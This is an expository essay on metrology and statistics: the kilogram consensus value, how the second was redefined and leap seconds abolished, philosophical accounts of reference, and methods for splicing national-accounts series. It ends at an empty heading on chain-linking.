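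Part of the improvement in 2024 came from a correction at PTB, which found that its analysis of X-ray spectra had underestimated the oxygen on the surface of its spheres. The correction raised the calculated mass of the surface layers by about 14 µg. Historical data showed that a similar error had affected PTB's 2019 and 2021 results. The remaining gap of 28 µg has a combined uncertainty of 18 µg, so it is compatible with chance.

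Agreement between silicon spheres is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the laboratories that use them rely on one Italian measurement of the spacing between atoms in the enriched crystal. If that measurement is wrong, the masses obtained from all the spheres will be wrong in the same direction. At the meeting covered in CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025), Stuart Davidson, who chairs the task group for the consensus value, called this reliance a potential single point of failure. PTB and the Italian institute have agreed to measure the spacing again with a new apparatus.

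### From three comparisons to one offset

CCM does not pass on the mean of the latest comparison directly. It averages the last three means, giving each the same weight, so that the kilogram does not jump whenever an experiment changes. For 2026 the calculation was

(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7) / 3 = −14.9 µg

The previous consensus value was −7 µg, so adopting this average would have changed it by −7.9 µg. CCM's rules allow it to limit a change to 5 µg in either direction, and after a review it adopted −12 µg.

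| In force from | Means averaged (µg) | Their average (µg) | Adopted mass of the old prototype | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | None | – | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 0.0, +12.4, −18.8 | −2.1 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | +12.4, −18.8, −15.2 | −7.2 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | −18.8, −15.2, −10.7 | −14.9 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The 0.0 in the second row represents the old prototype as BIPM last used it in 2014, and the +12.4 comes from the 2016 pilot study.

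BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* requires laboratories to reduce mass values based on the 2023 consensus value by 5 µg. A national standard with a value of 1 kg + 100 µg in February 2026 therefore had a value of 1 kg + 95 µg in March. The value fell because the unit had become larger by 5 parts in 10⁹, not because the metal had changed. To tell whether its standard is gaining or losing mass, a laboratory has to remove these adjustments first, which is easy because CCM publishes them.

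The adopted offsets of 0, −2, −7 and −12 µg moved slowly downward, while the mean of the experiments behind them fell by 31 µg between 2016 and 2019 and has risen since. The 2024 mean was the highest of the three key comparisons, yet the consensus value went down in 2026 because the 2016 mean of +12.4 µg dropped out of the average. Stock and Davidson (2020), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, had warned that the small first offset would "mask" the 31 µg fall. New silicon, a new value for the lattice spacing and a new way of measuring surface layers explained most of the German laboratory's share of that fall. The American result fell by 60 µg for unknown reasons.

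CCM also chose the uncertainty of 20 µg, although the statistical uncertainty of the 2026 average is only 4.7 µg. It chose 20 µg as typical of a mature experiment, and this is large enough to cover the disagreement between the most precise experiments. When the first consensus value came into force in 2021, nobody had to correct any masses, but 31 national laboratories had to adjust the uncertainties they publish for their services, according to BIPM's *Dissemination from the Consensus Value for the kilogram* (2023).

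### The metal cylinders that link the comparisons

CCM can average results from different years only if they share a reference. The participants and many of the experiments change from one comparison to the next. BIPM's platinum-iridium working standards provide that reference, linking the comparisons much as an overlap links two statistical series. The consensus value is an offset from the mass unit that these standards maintain. So seven years after the redefinition, an ordinary weight's *traceability*, its unbroken chain of comparisons back to the definition, still runs through these metal standards.

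Within a single comparison, the cylinders' unit must be "stable, but not accurate", as Stock and colleagues put it, because an error in it shifts every laboratory's result equally and leaves the differences between laboratories unchanged. The unit only has to stay constant for the weeks of weighing, but linking one comparison to another requires it to stay constant for years. If the cylinders had gained 5 µg between 2021 and 2024 without anyone noticing, BIPM would have assigned masses 5 µg too low to the travelling weights, and every laboratory's result would have appeared 5 µg higher.

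To avoid another shared loss of mass like the one it discovered in 2014, BIPM has since divided its twelve working standards into three tiers:

- Three standards "for exceptional use" come out once every five years. BIPM cleans and washes them first, to restore the mass they had when it compared them with the prototype in 2014.
- Three standards "for limited use" come out once a year, and BIPM recalibrates them every five years against the exceptional ones.
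- Six standards "for current use" serve for calibrations throughout the year. BIPM checks them once a year against the limited-use ones.

Handling should wear the most heavily used cylinders fastest, so wear shows up as a difference between tiers. Dirt from the air is harder to detect because it settles on used and unused cylinders alike. BIPM found the dirt only in 2019, when it washed the three exceptional standards and compared the other nine with them. Those nine had gained about 9 µg in five years. BIPM then began to allow for a steady yearly gain. By the next check, in 2024, the values of the lower two tiers were 3 µg too high, and BIPM reduced the estimated gain from 1.5 to 1 µg a year.

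CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) slightly overstates the case when it claims that, thanks to this care, any change from one comparison to the next comes solely from the experiments. BIPM estimates that its unit may have moved by 5 µg since 2021, and the mean rose by only 4.5 µg between the 2021 and 2024 comparisons, so that rise could come from the cylinders. The 31 µg fall between 2016 and 2019 is too large to have come from them, unless BIPM has badly misjudged their stability.

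### Is the limit on change a good idea?

Stock and Davidson explain that the 5 µg limit is meant to make the consensus value less sensitive to changes in the experiments and in the group of laboratories taking part. For example, if Canada had missed the 2024 comparison, the mean would have shifted by about 9 µg and the three-comparison average by about 3 µg, even though no weight had changed.

The task group had anticipated the 2026 adjustment. Minutes from CCM (2022) show that members expected the offset to reach about −18 µg once the 2016 study dropped out, and they wanted to avoid a step of that size. They considered leaving the 2023 change uncorrected because it was smaller than the uncertainty, but decided that laboratories should apply it. The best uncertainty available to ordinary customers was about 50 µg, so most users would not notice either way.

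The limit can also keep the kilogram that laboratories pass on away from the best current estimate of the defined one. In 2026 the gap was tiny. The adopted value of −12 µg is 2.9 µg from the three-comparison average, and it is closer than that average to the latest mean of −10.7 µg. It may even be the better value, because if PTB's results in 2019 and 2021 were each too low by the 14 µg it later found, the means for those years should have been about −14 and −11 µg, and the average of all three would be −12 µg. This is luck, however, since the limit applies in the same way whether a change comes from a corrected error or a new one.

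A harder test would come if the experiments had agreed for years and then all shifted by 30 µg because someone found an error common to them. After the first new comparison, the three-comparison average would move by 10 µg, but the limit would let the consensus value move by only 5 µg. That would leave the consensus value 25 µg from the latest mean, which is more than its stated uncertainty. Catching up would take six comparisons, or about eighteen years at the present interval of three years. Throughout that time, laboratories around the world would agree with one another but all be wrong by the same amount. CCM could avoid this, since its rule is to review each change and limit it only "if necessary", but it has not said how large an error would outweigh stability.

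### When the average could end

CCM intends to let laboratories pass on their own kilograms eventually. CCM's *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023) sets out the conditions:

- At least five experiments must have uncertainties of 40 parts in 10⁹ or less (40 µg in a kilogram), agree with the comparison's mean, and give consistent results in two successive comparisons.
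- At least three of them must have uncertainties of 20 parts in 10⁹ or less.
- The experiments must include two independent methods, such as Kibble balances and silicon spheres.
- The consensus value must be within 5 parts in 10⁹ of the latest comparison's mean.

The 2019 and 2021 comparisons did not meet these conditions. The 2024 results come much closer. Eight of the nine laboratories in the mean had uncertainties below 40 µg, and the gap between the consensus value and the latest mean has shrunk from 8 µg in 2023 to just over 1 µg. The second condition is harder to meet, because only the Canadian, American and German experiments had uncertainties below 20 µg. A common limit for agreement is twice the uncertainty of a result's deviation from the mean. For the Canadian result that limit is 19.8 µg, and the deviation was 20.2 µg, so it fails the test by 0.4 µg. Japan's experiment could not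 replace it because its uncertainty was 21 µg.

The task group had considered shortcuts in 2022, when the two most precise experiments still disagreed. It could have enlarged the best experiments' uncertainties, or applied a fixed correction to any stable experiment that disagreed with the mean. Members found none of the options very satisfactory and preferred to wait for the experiments to improve. The next comparison is due in 2027, and Davidson told CCM that all the conditions would probably be met if the results stayed consistent.

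Even then, BIPM might keep using an average for its own calibrations. It could rely on individual realisations, each with its own uncertainty, or supply an "international mean kilogram" from the continuing comparisons, with either the present uncertainty of 20 µg or a calculated one well below 10 µg. With the smaller uncertainty, the stability of the metal cylinders would matter more than it does now, because a drift of 5 µg would no longer be small compared with the uncertainty of the kilogram.

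## The second and UTC: when a stable definition leaves its original subject

The 2019 redefinition changed how metrologists define the kilogram, but a kilogram is still an amount of mass. The second, however, began as a fraction of the day. Metrologists twice gave it a steadier definition that matched an earlier length. The resulting unit no longer divides the day exactly, which led to a long dispute about whether the world's clocks should follow atomic time or the Earth's rotation.

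### From the day to the atom

Until 1956, a second was 1/86,400 of the mean solar day, the average time from one noon to the next. If the Earth's rotation slowed, the second became longer, and the mean solar day still had exactly 86,400 seconds, just as the prototype kilogram always had a mass of exactly one kilogram.

Astronomers discovered that the Earth's rotation was uneven by tracking other bodies. Harold Spencer Jones, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published the decisive analysis in *The Rotation of the Earth, and the Secular Accelerations of the Sun, Moon and Planets* (1939). The Moon, the Sun and the inner planets strayed from their predicted positions together, by amounts that depended on how fast each one moves across the sky. An unsteady clock would produce this pattern, because when a clock loses a second, every body seems to be ahead by the distance it covers in a second. It was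 logically possible that the Earth was steady and the rest of the solar system sped up and slowed down in step, but no known force could cause that. Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk later used ancient eclipse records in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation* (2016) to show that the day has lengthened by about 1.8 milliseconds a century on average. Tidal friction is the main cause.

*Report from the CCTF* (Dimarcq and Tavella, 2025) lists the official definitions. Dimarcq and Tavella are president and executive secretary of the CCTF, the international committee for time and frequency.

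| In force | One second | Origin of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1956 | 1/86,400 of the mean solar day | 24 × 60 × 60 |
| 1956 to 1967 | 1/31,556,925.9747 of the tropical year 1900 | Tables of the Sun's motion from 1895 |
| Since 1967 | 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from caesium-133 | Observations of the Moon, 1955 to 1958 |

The tropical year is the time the Sun takes to go once through the cycle of the seasons. It shortens by about half a second a century, which is why the definition of 1956 needed a date. The odd-looking number comes from tables by the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. At the start of 1900, according to the tables, the Sun was moving around the sky at 129,602,768.13 seconds of arc per century of 36,525 days. A full circle is 1,296,000 seconds of arc, so the year lasted

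(1,296,000 / 129,602,768.13) × 36,525 × 86,400 = 31,556,925.9747 seconds

The factor of 86,400 makes the new second as long as the old one was in Newcomb's data. He fitted his tables to observations from about 1750 to 1892, which astronomers had timed by the Earth's rotation, so his second is 1/86,400 of the average day in that period, or of the day around 1820. By 1956 the day was about a millisecond longer, so the new second was shorter than the mean solar second of that time by roughly 1 part in 10⁸. Metrologists could have matched the day of 1956, but astronomers would then have had to convert sixty years of tables, and changes in the Earth's rotation would soon have ended the match.

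Because nobody could go back and time the year 1900, astronomers measured the second by photographing the Moon against the stars and working out from tables when it should have been in that position. Markowitz, Hall, Essen and Parry did this for about three years while a caesium clock was running at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Frequency of Cesium in Terms of Ephemeris Time* (1958) reported their result as 9,192,631,770 cycles to the second, with an uncertainty of 20 cycles, which is 2 parts in 10⁹ or about 0.07 seconds in a year. The General Conference on Weights and Measures adopted their number in 1967. Drawing on the official reports, Mileti's *Special Session* (2026) finds that caesium was chosen for institutional and strategic reasons, including negotiations between institutions, as well as technical ones.

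Each new definition used a number that reproduced the previous second as closely as anyone could measure, so after two redefinitions the atomic second was still based on the length of a day around 1820.

### Leap seconds

A second that fits the day of 1820 is slightly too short for today's. When the average day lasts a little more than 86,400 atomic seconds, an atomic clock gains the excess on the Earth's rotation every day. In the early 1970s the excess was about 3 milliseconds a day, which adds up to about 1.1 seconds a year. The gap would keep growing at that rate even if the Earth's rotation stopped slowing down.

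International Atomic Time (TAI) counts atomic seconds without interruption, while UT1 measures how far the Earth has turned. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time in most countries, is a compromise between the two. Before 1972, timekeepers kept UTC near the Earth's rotation by slightly changing its rate, so a UTC second was not always an atomic second. Since then, UTC has run at the same rate as TAI, and whenever its difference from UT1 approaches 0.9 seconds, timekeepers add a leap second to the last minute of a day, which clocks show as 23:59:60.

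Timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds, most recently at the end of 2016. Over 45 years, that works out to an average day 1.6 milliseconds longer than 86,400 seconds. Leap seconds have come at irregular intervals because movements in the Earth's core, oceans and atmosphere also affect its rotation. Discover Magazine's *Timekeepers Ditch Leap Second Over Concerns of Digital Chaos* reports that they were necessary almost every year in the 1970s and 1980s, but that a temporary acceleration in the Earth's rotation then made them unnecessary for about seven years from the end of 1998.

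A leap second changes only the labels that people attach to moments. It doesn't change the atomic second or the Earth's rotation, so UTC and UT1 diverge again afterwards. In the 1970s the correction mattered to navigators who found their position from the stars and used UTC as a substitute for UT1. Dimarcq and Tavella calculate that a one-second error put a ship's position off by up to 400 metres at the equator. Today the specialists who monitor the Earth's rotation know UT1 to 10 microseconds and publish its difference from UTC, so navigators and astronomers can look it up.

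Leap seconds have become more disruptive. Computers do not easily handle a 61-second minute, and the Earth's rotation is so unpredictable that timekeepers can give only about six months' notice. In 2012 a fault in how the Linux operating system handled a leap second took Reddit and other services offline. Some large companies now "smear" the extra second over a whole day, which makes each second longer by 1 part in 86,400. Their clocks run smoothly and stay close to the Earth's rotation, but they do not show SI seconds that day, and companies that smear in different ways show different times. Most satellite navigation systems, including GPS, do not apply leap seconds, although Russia's GLONASS does.

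### The decision of October 2026

In 2022 the General Conference resolved to raise the limit of 0.9 seconds by 2035. The matter was urgent because the Earth had begun to turn faster, which raised the prospect of a negative leap second, in which clocks would skip 23:59:59. At a workshop in March 2025, specialists in the Earth's rotation put the probability of a negative leap second before 2035 at 25 to 30 percent, and that of an ordinary leap second slightly higher. No single model covers all the causes, so they combined partial models to get these figures.

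Nobody has applied a negative leap second. BIPM's *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026) compares the likely cost of preparing for one to that of the millennium bug. The draft also warns that organisations might abandon UTC for a satellite system's time if the change came too late. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* records that most member states wanted to act as fast as possible, and the committee that supervises BIPM chose 20 May 2027 as the date.

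The General Conference adopted the change at Versailles on 15 October 2026. From 20 May 2027 there will be no more leap seconds, and UT1 and UTC may differ by up to 3,600 seconds. 72news.ru's *Мировое время решили отвязать от вращения Земли* (2026), which relays the agency RIA Novosti, includes a passage from the adopted resolution. The passage contains the same limit as the January draft and the same expectation that UTC will remain continuous for several centuries.

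Press reports give very different estimates of how long the new limit will last. Infobae has more than a century; International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*, citing Scientific American, has more than 1,000 years; and Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026) has around 3,000. A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Suppose the day now lasts exactly 86,400 seconds and lengthens by 1.8 milliseconds a century. After T centuries the average excess has been 0.9T milliseconds over 36,525T days, so the gap is

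0.0009T × 36,525T ≈ 33T² seconds

This reaches 3,600 when T is about 10.5, or after roughly 1,050 years. Dimarcq and Tavella also give about a millennium. For the limit to last 3,000 years, days over that period would have to average only 3.3 milliseconds too long, whereas steady lengthening implies an average of 27. The longest estimates therefore require the day to almost stop lengthening. "Several centuries" is a cautious summary that allows for irregularities in the Earth's rotation.

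Setnam Shemar of the National Physical Laboratory maintains that UTC still keeps time with the Earth, according to *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026). He is formally right, because a limit on the gap still exists, but it is 4,000 times wider than the old one, and Dimarcq and Tavella themselves described an hour as similar to no limit. The 2022 decision, BIPM's *Resolution 4*, had asked for a proposed period after which the conference would review the new limit. The January draft contains only a request to monitor the gap and report on it. It also does not specify how to correct the gap once it reaches an hour, a correction the press has begun to call a "leap hour".

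Supporters of the change point out that civil time is already a loose guide to the Sun. Sundials and clocks differ by up to a quarter of an hour over the year, time zones add differences of up to two hours, and many countries move their clocks by an hour twice a year. This is a strong argument about daily life. Long before the gap between UTC and UT1 reached an hour, a country could realign noon with the Sun by changing its time zone instead of UTC. The argument is less relevant to the astronomers who objected that civil time should stay tied to the Earth's rotation, because that gap will grow, while a time zone's offset is fixed and known.

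Russia, whose GLONASS system is built around leap seconds, opposed the decision. Infobae reports that Russia cast the only vote against it. *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* also mentions opposition from the UK, so British delegates may have objected but not voted against it.

### One atom or several

While UTC moves away from the Earth's rotation, the atomic definition of the second is also due for replacement. The best caesium clocks have an uncertainty of about 1 part in 10¹⁶. Optical clocks, which use radiation with a frequency tens of thousands of times higher, have reached less than 1 part in 10¹⁸, equivalent to 3 nanoseconds in a century. More than fifty optical clocks exist or are under development, using at least twelve different atoms, ions or transitions.

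One proposal is to repeat what metrologists did in 1967 and fix the frequency of a single transition. With strontium-87, for example, the frequency would be exactly 429,228,004,229,873.0 Hz. The definition would be simple to state, and a laboratory with a strontium clock could realise it without any other clock. But metrologists would have to choose one transition while the field is still changing quickly. A laboratory with an ytterbium clock could realise the second only through the measured ratio between the ytterbium and strontium frequencies, and the uncertainty of that ratio would add to its own.

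The alternative is to fix a weighted geometric mean of several frequencies:

ν₁^w₁ × ν₂^w₂ × … = N Hz, where the weights w add up to 1

No atom oscillates at this frequency, and Dimarcq and Tavella call it "fictive". To use it, a laboratory needs at least one clock and the ratios between that clock's frequency and the others in the ensemble. If two species have equal weights and a ratio known to 5 parts in 10¹⁸, a laboratory with either clock could realise the second with an added uncertainty of 2.5 parts in 10¹⁸. Under a single-species definition, a laboratory with the chosen species would have no added uncertainty, while a laboratory with the other would have 5 parts in 10¹⁸. The ensemble divides the added uncertainty between laboratories and protects against a bad choice of species, but it makes every laboratory depend on measured ratios.

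The weights could stay fixed, or metrologists could update them by agreed rules as some clocks overtake others. In the second case they would also have to adjust N at each update, much as statistical offices join price indices with different weights. If r is the ratio ν₂/ν₁ and the weight of the first species changes from w to w′, continuity requires

N′ = N × r^(w − w′)

An error in the ratio r produces a step in the unit when the weight changes. If r is wrong by 5 parts in 10¹⁸ and the weight changes by 0.2, the step is 1 part in 10¹⁸. If such errors were independent, a hundred updates would shift the unit by a total of about 1 part in 10¹⁷. Users would probably accept steps this small, though some would dislike having to look up the definition by date.

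Updating the weights is less of a threat to the second than to a price index. Relative prices change all the time, so the weights of a price index affect what it measures, but the ratios between atomic frequencies have shown no drift. If those ratios are constant, every choice of species and weights gives an equally steady unit, and an update risks only the accuracy of the join. The choice between one atom and several is mainly about convenience and who bears the uncertainty.

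A third possibility is to fix another fundamental constant, as metrologists did with the Planck constant for the kilogram. Physicists do not yet know any suitable constant accurately enough, so nobody expects this soon.

The January draft resolution acknowledges that there is no consensus and sets 2030 as the target for a proposal. Some of the mandatory conditions are far from being met. Optical clocks of the same type in different laboratories do not yet agree to within 5 parts in 10¹⁸, and the measured ratios are noticeably inconsistent. Comparing the clocks is difficult partly because time passes faster at greater heights, by about 1 part in 10¹⁸ per centimetre, so laboratories have to know the gravity at their sites precisely. Another condition is continuity with the caesium second to within 3 parts in 10¹⁶, or about 10 nanoseconds a year, which is some seven million times stricter than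 the match of 1967. The time community has chosen to wait, although the kilogram was redefined despite similar disagreements between measurements.

### Did "second" keep its referent?

Philosophers have several accounts of how a term can keep referring to the same thing when its definition changes. In Saul Kripke's account in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), somebody who defines a metre as the length of the old metre bar at a certain time may be using that description only to fix which length "one metre" refers to, not to give the term's meaning. The term then refers to that length even in imagined cases where the bar's length is different. If somebody had heated the bar and made it longer, we would say that it would have been more than a metre long.

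The 1956 definition of the second fits this account well. It uses one year, 1900, to pick out a duration. If the Earth had moved more slowly in its orbit that year, the year would have contained more seconds of the same length. A caesium clock can then replace the year in the definition without changing what "second" refers to, because it picks out the same duration to within 2 parts in 10⁹.

The older definition is harder to classify, because it gave no date and people applied it to each day as it came. They may have been using the day to pick out a fixed duration, and later discovered that days had grown longer. Or a second may have been a fraction of whatever length the day happened to be, in which case the word acquired a new referent of almost the same size in 1956. Kripke's distinction clarifies the question, but the answer depends on what people intended. Before anyone had a clock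 steadier than the Earth's rotation, they had no reason to intend one rather than the other.

Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) was written for this kind of case. In relativity, an object has a rest mass m₀, which is the same at any speed v, and a relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity and that an object's mass does not depend on its speed. The first claim is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of rest mass, though the two masses are practically equal at ordinary speeds. Field argues that there is no fact about which one Newton meant. On his account, the word "mass" referred partly to each, and physicists later refined its reference.

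Before 1956, people similarly believed that every day has 86,400 seconds and that light travels equally far in every second. The first belief requires a second to be a fraction of the day, and the other requires it to be a uniform duration. In 1950 these two lengths differed by about 1 part in 10⁸, so hardly anyone needed to choose between them. Metrologists eventually chose the uniform duration. For another half-century, UTC used uniform seconds and also stayed close to the Earth's rotation by occasionally adding a second to a minute. Under the decision of 2026, UTC will mostly stop following the Earth's rotation.

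On Field's account, nobody was mistaken about what the old term meant, but the change still causes problems for people who relied on the part that was dropped. The Earth turns through 15 seconds of arc in each second of time, so a telescope whose software treats UTC as the Earth's angle currently misses its target by at most 13.5 seconds of arc. If UTC and the Earth's rotation differed by an hour, it would miss by 15 degrees. The software was correct by the standards of its time, but it will fail unless someone adds the published difference.

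Two other philosophers ask how anyone could know that a new standard is better. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang describes a circularity that affects every basic measurement. To measure temperature by the expansion of mercury, one must know how mercury expands with temperature, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer. Chang's solution is "epistemic iteration", in which people begin with a standard they cannot justify, use it to build better instruments, and then use those instruments to correct the original standard.

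Astronomers calibrated each new standard for the second against the one it replaced. They used the Earth's rotation to time the observations behind Newcomb's tables. Such tables helped them discover that the rotation was irregular, and they then calibrated the caesium clock against the Moon's motion. Caesium clocks now show the Earth's irregularities in far more detail.

Eran Tal, in *Making Time* (2016), finds the same process in the daily work of producing UTC. The definition describes an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. BIPM therefore averages the readings of about 450 clocks in 85 laboratories, giving more weight to the more predictable ones, and then corrects the average using the best caesium standards. To judge how well a clock runs, BIPM compares it with an average that already depends on such judgements. Tal argues that this is not a vicious circle, because metrologists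 partly decide how the idea of uniform time should apply to real clocks, and they revise their decisions when the clocks and the models of how they behave are inconsistent.

Chang and Tal explain better than Kripke or Field why atomic clocks are progress and not merely a new convention. But such progress assumes that people have settled which quantity they want to measure better. The Earth is a poor clock for measuring duration, but some people want to know which way the Earth is facing. They need to measure its angle, and improving atomic clocks does not make them a better measure of that angle.

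### Continuity of value and continuity of subject

When the rule for UTC changes on 20 May 2027, the old and new rules will give the same reading, so a comparison of UTC just before and just after midnight would show no break. A leap second would fail that test because it interrupts the count, but leap seconds have kept UTC close to the Earth's rotation since 1972.

A redefined unit can therefore keep its value at the changeover without continuing to track the same thing. To match the values, metrologists need to measure the old and new quantities against each other once, as Markowitz and colleagues did with the Moon and caesium. Whether the unit still tracks the same thing depends on whether the two quantities would keep agreeing under conditions that the comparison did not cover. A more precise measurement in 1958 would have brought the caesium second closer to Newcomb's, but the day would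 still have grown longer.

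## Joining an old series to a new one: splicing and chain-linking

Astronomers timed the Moon with a caesium clock for three years before they adopted the atomic second. A statistical office that replaces its method for measuring the economy also compares the old and new methods, often for a single year. But its users want comparable figures for earlier decades, when only the old method existed. To provide them, the office has to decide how large the gap between the methods would have been in those years.

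### Two ways to close the same gap

Suppose an official series for the size of an economy rises from 100 to 120 over ten years. Statisticians then introduce better sources and estimate the economy at 150 in the final year. Xₜ denotes the old series in year t, and X_T and Y_T denote the old and new values in that final year, T, where the two series overlap.

The *ratio splice*, which economists also call retropolation, multiplies every old figure by the same ratio:

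spliced value = Xₜ × (Y_T / X_T)

The ratio is 150/120 = 1.25, so the first year becomes 125 and growth over the period remains 20 percent. The alternative, *interpolation*, keeps the first year at 100 and spreads the gap over the years between:

spliced value = Xₜ × (Y_T / X_T)^(t/T)

The exponent is 0 in the first year and 1 in the last. The economy now grows by 50 percent, from 100 to 150. That is 4.1 percent a year, compared with 1.8 percent with the ratio splice.

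Both calculations use the same three numbers and differ only in the assumption about when the old series went wrong. The ratio splice is right if the old sources missed a fifth of the economy all along, while interpolation is right if they missed nothing at the start and then fell behind at a steady rate. For the family in the first section, the ratio splice suits a notebook that always missed the same share of purchases, and interpolation suits one that was complete when the family paid in cash but missed more as they began to use cards.

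Both methods can be justified in national accounts. Statisticians estimate gross domestic product (GDP) most thoroughly in a "benchmark" year, then carry the estimate forward using a smaller sample of goods and services. The sample can miss new activities, so the error may well grow with time, as interpolation assumes. On the other hand, a new benchmark usually draws on better data, which might have raised the old benchmark too if they had been available then.

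### A guess between the extremes

Because of that second possibility, de la Fuente (2009) proposed a compromise in *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series*. He assumes that the old series misses part of some emerging activities, such as a new service industry, and that these activities grow faster than the rest of the economy by a constant factor. The proportional error then also grows by a constant factor each year, so its yearly increases are small at first and larger later.

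The user has to supply one number, ρ, for the share of the final error that already existed at the start. Working with logarithms, let d be the gap in the overlap year, ln(Y_T / X_T). The error at the start is ρd, and it has to reach d after T years, so in year t it is

dₜ = d × ρ^((T − t)/T)

Adding dₜ to the logarithm of the old figure gives the spliced one. The table applies this to the example, assuming that the old series grew at a steady rate:

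| Method | First year | Fifth year after the start | Last year | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio splice | 125 | 136.9 | 150 | 20% |
| Mixed, ρ = 0.9 | 122.2 | 135.4 | 150 | 23% |
| Mixed, ρ = 0.5 | 111.8 | 128.3 | 150 | 34% |
| Mixed, ρ = 0.1 | 102.3 | 117.6 | 150 | 47% |
| Interpolation | 100 | 122.5 | 150 | 50% |

When ρ is 0.1, most of the error arises late in the period, so the values for the middle years are lower than under interpolation, although the first year's value is higher.

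De la Fuente applied the procedure to Spanish job figures. The national statistical institute, INE, had published new accounts based on the year 2000, which showed 7.55 percent more jobs for that year than the old accounts. INE took its 1995 figure as correct and essentially interpolated between the two years. This added about 1.5 percentage points to job growth in each of the five years, so the revised series showed output per job falling over the period, whereas the old accounts had shown a modest rise.

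Most of the extra jobs came from a redesigned labour force survey that was better at finding part-time workers. The old survey had already been missing such workers before 1995, so de la Fuente set ρ at 0.9, which adds only about 0.15 points a year to job growth. He concedes that nothing guarantees the value is correct, but the resulting productivity figures look more believable.

For the years back to 1955 he chose 0.1. A ratio splice would have raised an earlier estimate of Spanish employment in 1955 by 13 percent. The part-time workers accounted for about half of the break behind this increase. The other half arose because the accounts switched from counting people with work to counting jobs, so somebody with two jobs counted twice. But in the 1950 census only 0.55 percent of active workers reported a second occupation, and part-time work was much rarer than it later became. A bank's independent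 estimate of jobs in 1955 was also close to the earlier estimate.

The splice corrects an error for part-time workers, but for second jobs the old series correctly gave the number of people in work, and the splice converts it into an estimate of something else. De la Fuente acknowledges this difference when he advises users to rebuild the old series under the new definitions as far as possible before they splice, although the formula works without that step.

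### Nigeria and Spain

In 2014 Nigeria moved the base year of its accounts from 1990 to 2010, which raised its 2013 GDP by 89 percent and made it the largest economy in Sub-Saharan Africa. *Mismeasuring Long Run Growth* (Prados de la Escosura, 2014) examines how this should change the figures for earlier years. A ratio splice raises the 1990 figure by 89 percent as well. Interpolation leaves the 1990 figure unchanged and raises growth over the next 23 years by about 2.8 percentage points a year. Setting ρ at 0.5 would raise the 1990 figure by 37 percent and growth by 1.4 points a year. The choice matters to historians of Nigerian poverty and of Nigerian growth, but the size of the 2013 revision alone doesn't show which method is right.

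Ghana, Argentina and Italy have also had large upward revisions, but many small revisions can add up too. Spain has had accounts based on 1958, 1964, 1970, 1980, 1986, 1995, 2000 and 2008, and each ratio splice rescales all the earlier figures. Prados de la Escosura multiplies the ratios from 2008 back to 1970, which raises GDP in 1970 by 24 percent. He presents this as the gap from the direct estimate made for that year, but his ratios include the 14 percent step between the accounts based on 1964 and those based on 1970. The 24 percent is therefore the gap from the 1964-based accounts' figure for 1970, and the gap from the direct estimate is about 9 percent.

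His growth rates for the whole economy, in percent a year, are:

| Period | Ratio splice | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | 6.00 | 6.34 |
| 1974–1986 | 1.61 | 2.43 |
| 1986–2007 | 3.28 | 3.63 |
| 1958–2008 | 3.70 | 4.15 |

A version that follows the official mixture of splices gives growth of 3.74 percent a year over the fifty years. These are logarithmic rates, so at 3.70 percent the Spanish economy became about 6.4 times as large between 1958 and 2008, and at 4.15 percent about 8 times. The slowdown after 1974 also looks less severe with interpolation.

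Only part of the difference comes from the splice. For 1964 to 1980, Prados de la Escosura also replaced the official figures for industry and construction with a reconstruction by the economist Gandoy, who adjusted for the prices of products and inputs separately and found faster growth. The gap between the methods is widest in the 1970s, when Prados de la Escosura's gives growth of 5.0 percent a year and the other gives 3.4. The years from 1986 to 1995 are a cleaner test of the splice because he changed nothing else, and his estimate of growth was still higher, at 3.6 percent a year instead of 2.9.

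Prados de la Escosura prefers interpolation partly because the results of the ratio splice look absurd when he extends them into the nineteenth century. They imply that Spain's income per head matched France's from 1850 to 1913 and was 15 percent above Italy's from 1850 to 1935. With interpolation, it was about 80 percent of France's and 90 percent of Italy's. This comparison is a sensible check because it uses evidence from outside the Spanish accounts, but it isn't independent, since the French and Italian series have splices of their own. If statisticians made those splices by ratio, Spain's interpolated income would look too low in comparison.

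He thinks that de la Fuente's ρ is arbitrary and offers a variant of interpolation without it, which is meant to put more of the correction into the later years. It takes a weighted geometric average of the old series and the ratio-spliced one, with the weight shifting towards the latter. But if r is the ratio Y_T/X_T, the formula as printed gives

Xₜ^(1 − t/T) × (r × Xₜ)^(t/T) = Xₜ × r^(t/T)

which is ordinary interpolation again. Prados de la Escosura acknowledges that the main shortcoming of his variant is that it assumes no error in the starting year. That is also a guess, and de la Fuente's procedure lets users make a different one when they have outside evidence, as he had for Spanish employment in 1955.

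The UN Statistics Division's draft *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018) urges caution about both mechanical methods. For example, international rules now count research and development as investment. An office that knows today's ratio of research to other investment could estimate past research by assuming the ratio was the same in every earlier year, which the handbook calls "a bold assumption". If companies kept their laboratories running in recessions but stopped buying machines, a fixed ratio would make past slumps in investment look deeper than they were. The handbook recommends that offices first look for source data from which to recalculate the old figures, and use fixed ratios only where no other evidence exists.

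### Chain-linking and drift

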